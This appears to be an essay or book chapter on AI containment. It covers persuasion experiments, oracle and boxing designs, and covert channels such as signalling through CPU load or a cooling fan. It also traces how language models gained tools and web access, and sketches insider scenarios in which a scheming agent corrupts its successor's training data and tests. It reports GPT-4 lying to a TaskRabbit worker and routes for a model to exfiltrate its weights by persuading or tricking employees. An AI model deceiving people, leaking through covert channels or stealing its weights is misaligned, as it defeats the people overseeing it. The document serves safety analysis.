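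Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were poor at noticing inaccurate ones. This resembles Tuxedage's plan to argue faster than the gatekeeper could think, although Hackenburg and colleagues could not establish why more claims persuade people.

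The result suggests that limiting the length and pace of a boxed AI's messages would be a simple precaution. It would not make the AI harmless, since the slowed version was still about as persuasive as a coached debater. The delay was also just a timer, so the experiment didn't test an AI that, like Vinge's fast prisoner, would use the wait to write a better message.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

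These experiments support the reply that a real system would be more persuasive than the people who played the AI, at least in short text conversations. They don't measure how often a guard would give in. The participants had not resolved to resist, did not know that they might be dealing with a dangerous AI, and had at most a pound to lose. Those closest to the gatekeeper's situation were the people who opposed the position at the start. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. But changing your mind about a policy is much easier than breaking a resolution when you know someone is trying to make you break it.

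Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had gone. The fading would matter a good deal in an election campaign but less for a gatekeeper such as SoundLogic, who let the AI out and changed his mind only afterwards.

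## Designs for containment and their cost in usefulness, 2010 to 2021

A guard may give in to persuasion, so it makes sense to design the box to depend less on the guard. Philosophers and computer scientists published several such designs between 2010 and 2021. Much of their thinking comes from an old problem in ordinary computer security, and nearly every design makes the AI safer but less useful.

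### Leaks from an ordinary program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, asked how to run a program you don't trust on data you want to keep private. He was not thinking about AI. A firm might, for example, run a supplier's tax program on its accounts. The operating system can keep the program away from the firm's other files, but the program has to read the accounts to do its job, and it may pass them on to the supplier. Unlike a mistake in the tax calculation, a leak usually leaves the firm no evidence.

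Lampson listed the leaks he could think of. The program could save the accounts in a file for the supplier to read later, or send them in a message. It could encode a few digits in the bill, since the supplier gets a copy. It could also signal without writing anything. On systems that don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it, the program could send one bit at a time by opening and closing a file that the supplier's other software keeps trying to write to. The load on the computer can also carry a message. In an example from the computer science department at the University of North Carolina (UNC), a program computes for a fixed interval to send a 1 and sleeps for the same interval to send a 0, while an accomplice watches how busy the machine is. Lampson called the load a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information at all.

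Lampson's rule of total isolation would stop every leak on the list by forbidding a confined program to call any other program, including the operating system. He thought this quite impractical, and suggested letting it call other programs that are either trusted or confined too. The customer would decide what appears on the bill, and the operating system would disguise the program's effect on the machine, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Since that could use a lot of computing resources, he also offered a less demanding option, which is to limit how much a covert channel can carry and accept the leak that remains. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close the other channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones would reduce performance unreasonably.

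Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The Omegas in Tegmark's story follow this rule when they wipe Pandora's Box after every job. The rule would be much harder to apply to an AI research agent, which needs a record of its earlier steps to finish a long task.

### Four ways to confine an AI

Containing an AI is harder than confining the tax program in Lampson's example, which can leak only to an accomplice who knows what to look for. An AI's output might persuade someone who has never heard of the AI, or might itself be a program that someone runs. Later authors disagreed about what to restrict.

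The philosopher David Chalmers proposed restricting what reaches the AI. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about one of his talks, reports four rules: create the AI in a simulated world, leave no "red pills" in it (clues that the world is a simulation, after the film *The Matrix*), allow no input from outside, and go slowly. People could watch the simulation, but the AI could not see their reactions, because Chalmers feared it would otherwise learn to manipulate them into releasing it. Unlike Vinge's fast prisoner, which learns a little about its guard from each reply, the minds in Chalmers's simulation would get no replies.

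An AI that knows nothing about our world can't do much for it, though. People might still copy out mathematics or engineering it came up with inside the simulation, and its work would then affect the outside world. Chalmers accepted this in the paper that followed in 2010, *The Singularity*, where he wrote that a perfect seal is "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI has to affect us somehow to be of any use. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes the phrase in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Chalmers also thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would.

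Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom chose to restrict what the AI may do. Their paper *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examines oracles, AIs that only answer questions, where the danger lies in the answers themselves. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong lists traps, social engineering (manipulating people into breaking their own rules) and simple dependence on the oracle, which doesn't involve an escape. He concludes that oracles are not particularly safe but are "strictly safer" than general AIs. That seems right if people are equally suspicious of both, but they would lose some of the advantage if they followed an oracle's advice more readily because they believed it was safe.

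Yampolskiy (2011) went further and restricted the form of the questions and answers. *Leakproofing the singularity* took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol meant to delay harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. Yampolskiy feared that open-ended answers would leave room for social engineering and hidden messages, so he allowed only "safe questions", which people could answer without the AI if they had enough time. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and no idea which is better. The AI may name the one to test first. Its answer is a single bit, and if it is wrong, the scientist is no worse off than after an unlucky guess. If the AI is always right, it saves a year and a half on average. However, people have already done the hard part, finding the two candidates.

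Yampolskiy also worried about covert channels. His later essay *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that uses its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, still states two of Lampson's rules. It also describes ways an AI could get out without any effort of its own, such as during a war, a terrorist attack or a raid by robot-rights activists.

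In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy had the more limited aim of a container in which developers could test an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with human-level ability or better across most kinds of work) before using it. They feared that the AI might tamper with the tests, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous. Because the container is for testing, it can cut off more of the AI's abilities than a permanent box could. But developers would learn little about how the AI would do real work from a test that allows only multiple-choice answers. A container also does not solve the problem, raised by Bostrom, of an AI that behaves well because it is being tested.

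None of this was close to a design an engineer could build. In their 2018 critical review, *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby judged that the language for describing AGI and its containment was still too undeveloped for practical use.

### An oracle with nothing to gain

The designs so far put obstacles in the AI's way but don't remove any reason it might have to get past them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to remove that reason. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it.

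Someone might ask Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle to predict a company's profit next quarter. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero as soon as it answers, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, at random, the system instead hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic process stores the hidden answer, waits for the company's results and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

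If *F* is the true profit and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* can be the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². On average, this score is highest when *o* is the expected value of *F*. (If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 has an average squared error of 4, and an answer of 8 has an average squared error of 8.) The oracle therefore does best by giving the profit it would expect if nobody read its answer. A manipulative answer gains it nothing, because it gets a reward only when nobody reads the answer.

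The price is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody has heard from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Whenever the public heard a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero in erasures but not in ordinary use, where its answers were always somewhat out of date by the time anyone had read them. (A prediction of 10.5 would have made itself true, but the network had no reason to give it.)

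The design also limits people to questions whose answers the automatic process can score. Anyone who asks whether a medical treatment works, for example, must be ready to test that treatment whenever an erasure happens. The design also controls only an AI whose goal is the reward. An AI that had picked up a different goal in training could still pursue it through the answers people read.

### How much an answer can carry

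Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that people believe are safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. A longer list might contain research projects. The keepers could fund the oracle's choice and a random project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

The width of such a channel can be measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two answers, so the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options carries two bits. Twenty such answers carry 40 bits, enough to distinguish about 1.1 trillion answer sheets.

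Suppose the keepers ask for a program and receive one 40,000 characters long, or roughly a thousand lines. Computers usually store a character in eight bits, but much of a program is predictable from what comes before, so assume each character carries only one bit of information. The program still carries about 40,000 bits, as much as a thousand of the answer sheets. The number of different programs the AI could have sent has about 12,000 digits.

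The meaning of the bits matters as much as their number. The keepers wrote the four options under each question, so they can decide beforehand how they would respond to all 80. The program's possible meanings were not fixed in advance, because its effects depend on the machine that runs it, the files on that machine and perhaps the date. It may do what the keepers asked and something else as well. Its length is not a reliable guide to its danger, since a command that deletes everything on a disk can fit into a dozen characters.

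Even the answer sheet is less safe than it looks, because the keepers can approve each of its 80 options without having checked the trillion possible combinations. In a similar case that Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss, the keepers trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which take ten bits to express. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they start the second oracle. Otherwise, the oracles might each supply a half that is harmless alone but dangerous when combined with the other. For the same reason, a low-bandwidth oracle must be designed to maximize only the reward for its next answer, or it could spread a plan over its answers to many questions.

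Lampson's less demanding option, limiting a covert channel's capacity, could be a good defence against self-exfiltration but almost no defence against a short harmful message. At one bit per second, a channel could carry the 40,000 bits of the program in about eleven hours, but a one-terabyte set of weights would take about 250,000 years.

A narrow channel would also stop an AI research agent from delivering code, which would remove most of its usefulness. Researchers could still ask it which of four experiments to run first. If it kept choosing well, they would probably want to hear its reasons, then its suggestions for a fifth experiment, and the channel would widen without the AI having to persuade anyone to widen it.

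### No perfect test for harm

Keepers who want programs from an AI could inspect each one and run only the harmless ones. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no inspection method can always tell which programs are harmless. Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no method can do this for every program and every input.

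The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone has a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and its input, it always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with an input *I*, and suppose you want to know whether *T* ever stops.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. The first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world so that it can't hurt anyone. The second carries out an action that certainly harms people.
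4. HaltHarm reaches the second instruction only if *T* stops. It therefore harms people if *T* stops and is harmless if *T* runs forever.
5. Give HaltHarm to the harm-checker without running it. If the checker answers "harmful", *T* stops. If it answers "harmless", *T* never stops.
6. The same trick works for every *T* and *I*, so the harm-checker solves the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so the perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

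To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program on any input and that it can harm people. Containing it would require the perfect checker, so in their view strict containment is impossible.

The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It concerns a checker that must handle arbitrary programs, as Yampolskiy also points out in *On Controllability of AI*. Particular programs can be easy to judge, and even hard ones can sometimes be settled. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the search for "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them, and in 2016 there were about 40 candidates of one small size that nobody had been able to prove run forever. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case of that size in 2024.

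A practical checker may refuse whatever it cannot verify. For example, it could spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless, and block the program if it finds none. Given HaltHarm and a difficult *T*, it would run out of time and block the program. It doesn't have to solve the halting problem, because it doesn't have to be right about the programs it blocks. The theorem rules out a checker that both stops every harmful program and passes every harmless one. Keepers can still stop every harmful program if they accept blocking some harmless ones, which again trades usefulness for safety.

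Keepers can also block an action without predicting it. In the proof, HaltHarm does its damage through one clearly labelled instruction. If a box let the program run but blocked that instruction when the program reached it, it would prevent the harm whether or not *T* stopped. The harness around a coding agent does roughly this with each command.

Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification, which proves that a program has certain properties, works for restricted programs such as train-scheduling software. They don't think it can help with a superintelligence, because a machine meant to fight epidemics or poverty has to take in the state of the world and can't be restricted in that way. A cautious checker might then refuse almost everything useful. They also admit that people use their phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, and say that computability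 theory can't be used to determine whether the same practical confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence.

The real problem is in one respect harder than the one in the theorem, because harmful instructions in real programs aren't labelled. To stop the agent that removed a filter from the training data, a checker would have needed to know what the filter was for.

### Safe but useless

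Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that no compromise between containment and usefulness is good enough for a superintelligence. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall how they used to answer people who believed in boxing. They said that it isn't hard to stop an AI from affecting the world, for example by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete, but that such an AI would be "safe, but useless", because it couldn't cure cancer or invent anything. To get those benefits, people have to let the AI affect the world, and asking it to invent a new technology gives it a very wide channel for doing so.

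In their example, the AI may talk to only one person, Alice. Her employers hope that, through her, the AI will produce technology that no human could have produced alone. Alice will almost certainly have to do many things that she doesn't fully understand, so the AI will in effect be able to act physically through her.

Even if Alice were loyal and suspicious and never thought of opening the box, she would still be carrying out plans whose purpose she can't see. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would apply even if the gatekeeper had won every AI-box game. They say that people often take them to mean that a clever enough AI could manipulate any gatekeeper. They believe it probably could, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

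It holds only if Alice can't check the work. People can sometimes check a result without understanding how it was found. For example, a simple program can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof, and the proof is then just as good whoever wrote it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that checking that an invention does what it should *and nothing else* would be like studying a machine from an advanced alien race with a strong reason to trick you. This seems right for a new drug or a large program, but much less convincing for a proof. An AI that only proved theorems might be reasonably safe and still worth having, though it would provide only a small part of what people want from a superintelligence.

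The argument is also weaker for systems of moderate ability. A good engineer can usually check an AI's work if a good engineer could have done it, and Alice knows what she is carrying out. Such an AI may also fail to escape an imperfect box, or be detected while trying. Lampson remarked that a misbehaving program might well be trapped because it tried to escape. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) therefore grades systems by their potential to escape. Conventional software needs only ordinary security. Advanced reinforcement learners, which may deliberately look for flaws in their environment, need close monitoring. At the top level permanent confinement is impossible, but the guide maintains that people could still benefit from a contained AGI in a limited capacity if the software, hardware and staff were all well protected.

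Alexey Turchin (2021) makes a similar case, borrowing from the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, which relies on several levels of defence. He considers confinement a poor solution by itself, but thinks it could stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure. Many layers together, he thinks, might hold an AI of about human level, though not a superintelligence. If three layers each stopped nine escape attempts in ten, and failed independently, only one attempt in a thousand would succeed. But they may not fail independently, because a capable AI would look for a route that avoids all three, and a single employee with the right permissions might be able to switch them all off.

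On balance the reply seems correct, and for today's AI systems it matters more than the original argument. But it assumes that somebody does the checking. The engineer who approved the change to the training data could have understood it but was busy. An agent that produces more code than its colleagues can read puts them in Alice's position, even if it is no cleverer than they are. Careful review would prevent that, but it would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Yudkowsky and Soares expected that if one company accepted tight limits on its AI, the future would belong to a more reckless competitor's AI.

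## How language models were given tools and internet access, 2019 to 2024

The first of the six assumptions was that developers would want to keep a powerful AI sealed off. Between 2019 and 2024, OpenAI and its competitors instead let language models run code, then use the web, then use people's accounts and whole computers. The companies usually took some precaution and explained why they thought it was enough. Each step also looked small compared with the one before, so it was never obvious that they were letting an AI out of a box.

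### Holding back GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 had no tools and could only continue text that someone gave it. OpenAI still withheld the weights, training data and training code, and published a much smaller model instead. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords).

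OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would misuse it, and its announcement does not mention any danger that GPT-2 might act by itself. The company knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it mainly wanted to allow time for discussion. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model nine months after the announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which accompanied the full model, reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Readers had also rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72).

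So a leading developer was willing to hold back a model for safety reasons, at least for nine months and while it had no commercial product.

### A sandbox and a simple browser, 2021

OpenAI next ran code written by Codex, its 2021 language model for writing programs. (The coding agent described earlier is a later product with the same name.) In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested the original Codex on 164 programming problems by running its answers to see whether they worked. They generated 200 answers to each problem, or 32,800 programs for one evaluation, far more than anyone would want to read before running them.

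Chen and colleagues ran the programs in a sandbox that imitated the host computer's resources, so that a program could not reach the real ones. A firewall blocked every network connection except those needed to control the experiment. They wanted to stop the programs from changing the host, staying on it after the test, or sending data out, because some public code is malicious and generated programs are often wrong. This is Lampson's problem of running a program you don't trust, and it arises whether or not the model has goals. The sandbox protected only OpenAI's computers. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggested code that programmers then ran on their own machines.

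At the end of the same year, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to answer questions using a text-only browser with access to the live web. The model could send a query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, search within a page, go back, save a quotation as a reference, or stop, but it could not fill in a form. In 56% of comparisons, people preferred the best version's answers to those of the humans who had demonstrated the task.

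Nakano and colleagues warned that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened upon it. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only search and follow existing links. They acknowledged that a more capable system might find a way around those limits, citing Max Harms's science-fiction novel *Crystal Society*, but thought WebGPT far too weak to do so. They argued that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise with the models' capabilities, "even at train time", and suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access. They did not say how capable a model would have to be before it should be denied access.

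### Testing GPT-4 for self-copying

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became the organisation METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC connected the model to a simple program that ran the code it wrote, let it reason in writing, and let it delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this agent could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust when running on a rented cloud computer with a little money and a paid account for using a language model.

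Such a copy would have been a second run of the agent program, paying to use a model that stayed on a company's servers, so it would not have needed GPT-4's weights. The company could have stopped it by closing the account, if somebody noticed. ARC's separate tasks included setting up an open-source model on a new server, sending a phishing message to a particular person, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

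In the TaskRabbit exchange, which became famous, the model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

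*AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring a worker. The exchange is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could plan a way around an obstacle, but it is evidence that the model could deceive someone when a lie helped with the task. Unlike a gatekeeper, the worker had no authority over GPT-4 and no reason to think an AI was asking.

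ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task) and had no access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. It wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge the released model. OpenAI released GPT-4 without these steps, so the test was a useful precedent but a rather weak safeguard.

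The same report gives an example of how much tools could add to GPT-4's abilities. A tester gave the model a literature search, a web search, a chemical database, a chemical synthesis planner and a way to check whether a compound was on sale. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, GPT-4 used these to find similar chemicals that could be bought. The tester ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not establish why.

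### Plugins, home-made agents and coding agents, 2023 and 2024

Nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, arguing that a model limited to its training data is often out of date and can do little for its users. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could only fetch pages, and its code plugin ran Python programs behind a firewall. But a plugin from the software company Zapier connected ChatGPT to thousands of other applications, including email. A model that could send email through a user's account had far more access than WebGPT, whose safety had depended on being unable to fill in forms. OpenAI acknowledged that plugins could cause harmful or unintended actions, and first offered them to a small group of developers and paying subscribers.

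Fetching web pages carries some risk because each request also sends information out. If a model chooses the address, it can include a message that whoever runs the site can read. WebGPT could follow only links that already existed, which mostly prevented this, although it still wrote its own search queries.

Within days of the plugin announcement, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that called GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal the user typed in. It could search the web, save files and run code on the user's computer. By default it asked the user to approve each action, but a "continuous mode", which came with a warning that it was dangerous, let it act without approval. Auto-GPT and other home-made agents often got stuck, but they showed that a company selling access to a model does not decide what the model is connected to, since any customer can write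 software that connects it to other tools.

Some researchers checked actions by hand. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, a 2024 paper on an agent that used ordinary websites, reports that the agent could take harmful actions, such as unwanted transactions, so the researchers approved every action before it ran. That is practical for an experiment, but the largest version of WebGPT made 64 attempts at each question, with up to 100 browsing actions per attempt. A person checking it the same way might have had to approve 6,400 actions for one answer.

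In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, one of the first commercial coding agents, which had a command shell, a code editor and a web browser inside a sandboxed computer. In October Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic advised customers to use a virtual machine with few privileges, keep passwords away from the model, and restrict which websites it could visit. One reason was prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The company argued that it was better to introduce the ability while models were still fairly weak, so that people could find problems before mistakes could do more harm.

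Developers still disagree about how much isolation a coding agent needs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents' source code, found an elaborate sandbox in OpenAI's Codex, an optional one in Claude Code, and none in Mistral Vibe.

### Why developers added access

Developers most often justified giving models tools and internet access by saying that the models were too weak to be dangerous. Even people who accepted the older arguments about superintelligence found this persuasive, and Nakano and colleagues cite Bostrom's book in the same passage that defends live web access. As far as anyone knows, they were right about WebGPT. Results with later models were also reassuring. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, failed all 100 trials of tasks involving self-copying and acquiring resources, although it completed some of the steps.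 But this justification holds only while models are weak. When a model improves, people have already built products and habits around its predecessor's access, and someone has to argue for taking that access away.

Customers also paid for access. Copilot began charging individual programmers $10 a month in 2022, and ChatGPT's subscribers were among the first to get plugins. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of If Anyone Builds It that an AI is more profitable if it can read your email and search the web. They cite Microsoft and Apple, which built AI into their software with access to people's email, photos and calendars, and add that this produces far too many interactions for people to monitor. OpenAI had not faced this commercial pressure when it held back GPT-2, but a company that removes tools and internet access from a model already on sale takes something away from its customers.

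Developers also had a more technical reason to give models tools. A model learns to use tools largely by using them, so isolating it from them would prevent most of that learning. GPT-3 could not operate WebGPT's browser at first, because it had not learned the format of the commands from ordinary text. Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people browsing. They then collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers that models had produced with the browser, and used these preferences to improve the model further.

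This reason is sound but easy to overstate, because a model can learn by imitating recordings without a live connection. WebGPT's best version used imitation and then picked the best of many attempts, and reinforcement learning added little to that combination. Anthropic said that, for safety reasons, it gave Claude no internet access while training it to use a computer, and that practice on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, carried over surprisingly well to other software. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs aren't given internet access during training, but that is too general, because WebGPT had it. Developers can evidently train some tool use in isolation, with recorded pages or simulated services, but the model then gets no practice with whatever these substitutes leave out.

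OpenAI's competitors were also connecting language models to search engines. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, connected its GopherCite model to Google's search engine in 2022, a few months after WebGPT, and Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine early in 2023. OpenAI said publicly that it was worried about racing. It spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4 and asked forecasters how different launch plans would affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, although it knew the launch might speed up the race. Fear of rivals may not have decided the matter, since the company also had customers waiting.

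### From persuasion to the theft of weights

By 2023 many language models were already connected to the internet, so there was little point in asking whether one could talk its way onto it. Their weights were still on the developers' servers, and Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent AI, argued that the priority was to keep them there. In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), he proposed that the key question about misalignment was whether a model could steal its own weights.

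Leike counts a model as under your control if you can shut it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. For the near future, he suggests, a good rule of thumb is whether it runs on your servers. A model there may still do harm, but you can stop it once you notice, which puts a limit on the harm still to come. If the model is on someone else's server, the people in charge may not answer or cooperate. A theft is also probably impossible to reverse, because copies are easy to make and hard to find. (For a model with published weights, such as GPT-2 after 2019, the question no longer arises.)

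Leike writes that a model could get its weights out by persuading an employee to take them, tricking an employee into doing so, or breaking through the security of the computers it runs on. The first two resemble the tactics used on Steve in Tegmark's story. Leike therefore keeps the old worry about persuasion but applies it specifically to the weights. He argues that a developer should test whether a model can persuade the developer's engineers and find flaws in the developer's servers, then compare the results with the strength of the protections around the weights. Limiting the number of employees who can reach the weights directly reduces the number a model could persuade to take them.

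Leike argues that the skills ARC tested, earning money and maintaining copies, matter only after a model has stolen its weights. He expects models to learn these skills before they can steal their weights, because many more people could do those things than could carry out the theft. A model could also steal its weights without being good at AI research, since it would only have to get some existing software for running models to work. Leike concludes that once a model is capable of the theft, its developer must show that it is aligned well enough not to make a serious attempt.

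Leike was less alarmed than Bostrom about what a model would do after escaping. He thought it would probably fall behind newer models, because improving itself would take a great many chips and world-class research skills. It might instead find work, quite possibly criminal, to pay for its computing, and it could do serious harm that way without taking over the world. He also pointed out that tighter security has an awkward side effect, since only a more capable model could get past it, and that model would do more damage outside.

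Leike's argument is practical because companies already want to protect their weights from thieves, so they would give up little by adopting this defence. His rule of thumb is the weak point, because a model on your own servers is under your control only if you can find the running copies and somebody notices when one misbehaves. That was a fair assumption about a chatbot in 2023, but it is less safe for an agent with permission to start jobs on the company's cluster.

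### Who gave up on boxing?

By 2023, people in AI safety were arguing about whether their own field was partly responsible for language models being connected to the internet. In one version of the history, Yudkowsky convinced people who had proposed boxes that no box would hold a superintelligence, and they stopped proposing them. Safety researchers then put little pressure on companies to isolate their models, and were dismayed when companies connected them to the internet. If researchers had campaigned for boxing, OpenAI might have released plugins a year or two later, or at least published its precautions in more detail.

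People who take this view usually accept that a superintelligence would eventually escape. They object that the argument about superintelligence discredited measures that would have slowed weaker systems down or given warning of an escape attempt. One of them compares this to chess, where he loses to a strong program even when it starts without its queen, but usually wins if it starts without its rooks too.

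Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies would never have agreed to box their AI. They recall sceptics telling them fifteen years ago that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action, and they say the idea that companies might box their AI now seems "rather quaint". In their account, companies connect their models to everything they can because it is profitable, and smaller groups attach each new model to whatever tools they can find. They also repeat their earlier arguments that a safely boxed AI is useless and that a more reckless rival would overtake any company that built one.

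Some researchers did ask for boxing, though it seems nobody organised a campaign for it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy published their requirements for a test container in 2016, and Nakano and colleagues called for a rising burden of proof in the WebGPT paper, which introduced web access. Safety researchers never agreed that boxing was worthless, and some objected to WebGPT's access because keeping models offline might gain a few months or years.

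OpenAI accepted several limits, so the claim that no company would have done so is also too strong. It held back GPT-2, built a firewall around the code that Codex wrote, and gave WebGPT a browser that could not submit a form. It adopted these limits when it gave up little by doing so. Safety researchers probably could not have persuaded it to seal off GPT-4, but they might have persuaded it to publish its sandbox designs or delay the plugins that acted through users' accounts. It is much more doubtful that such limits would have lasted once customers wanted an agent to send their email.

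## Scenarios in which the AI never has to break out, 2025 and 2026

The tools that AI companies built for customers were just as useful to their own researchers. In 2025, writers on AI safety began to describe catastrophes that start inside a company, with a model that nobody outside has used. The AI in these accounts might be able to escape, but it has little reason to, because it already works where the company keeps its chips and code and develops its next model.

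### Danger before release

In January 2025 METR, the testing organisation that grew out of ARC, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. AI companies' safety policies mostly relied on testing models before public release. METR pointed out that this approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but that a powerful model can endanger the public before its release.

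METR described three such dangers. Thieves could steal the weights, and employees could misuse the model. The model could also sabotage research, copy its weights off the company's hardware, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it, in pursuit of goals that nobody intended. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this if the company has already used the model for months. If the company stops using the model, the risks of using it end, but thieves can still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

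METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to monitor that use, and to tell the public what they found. It still thought tests before public release were necessary.

This is hard to dispute as a point about timing, but it does much less to show how likely the dangers are. Theft and misuse require only a thief or a bad employee, and such people certainly exist, whereas the third danger requires a model that is both misaligned and capable enough to do serious damage.

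### How an agent could affect its successor

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) looks more closely at the third danger. Stix and colleagues were especially worried about scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, and about what a scheming AI could do if a company used it for AI research.

Suppose a company's agents learned to hide their failures because hidden failures scored better in training. The company now uses these agents to help build its next model. The agents could affect that model at three points.

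The agents may produce some of the training data for a new model. They write practice tasks and example answers, filter documents, and score the new model's attempts. If they give high scores to answers that hide a failure, training will strengthen the new model's tendency to hide failures. Maheshwari and colleagues list other things an agent could corrupt, including the training code and the reinforcement learning environments. They warn that such changes could compound and be hard to detect.

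The agents may also help to test the new model, and could leave out a test it might fail or understate a bad result. Even honest testing might miss misalignment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a later Apollo report, reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

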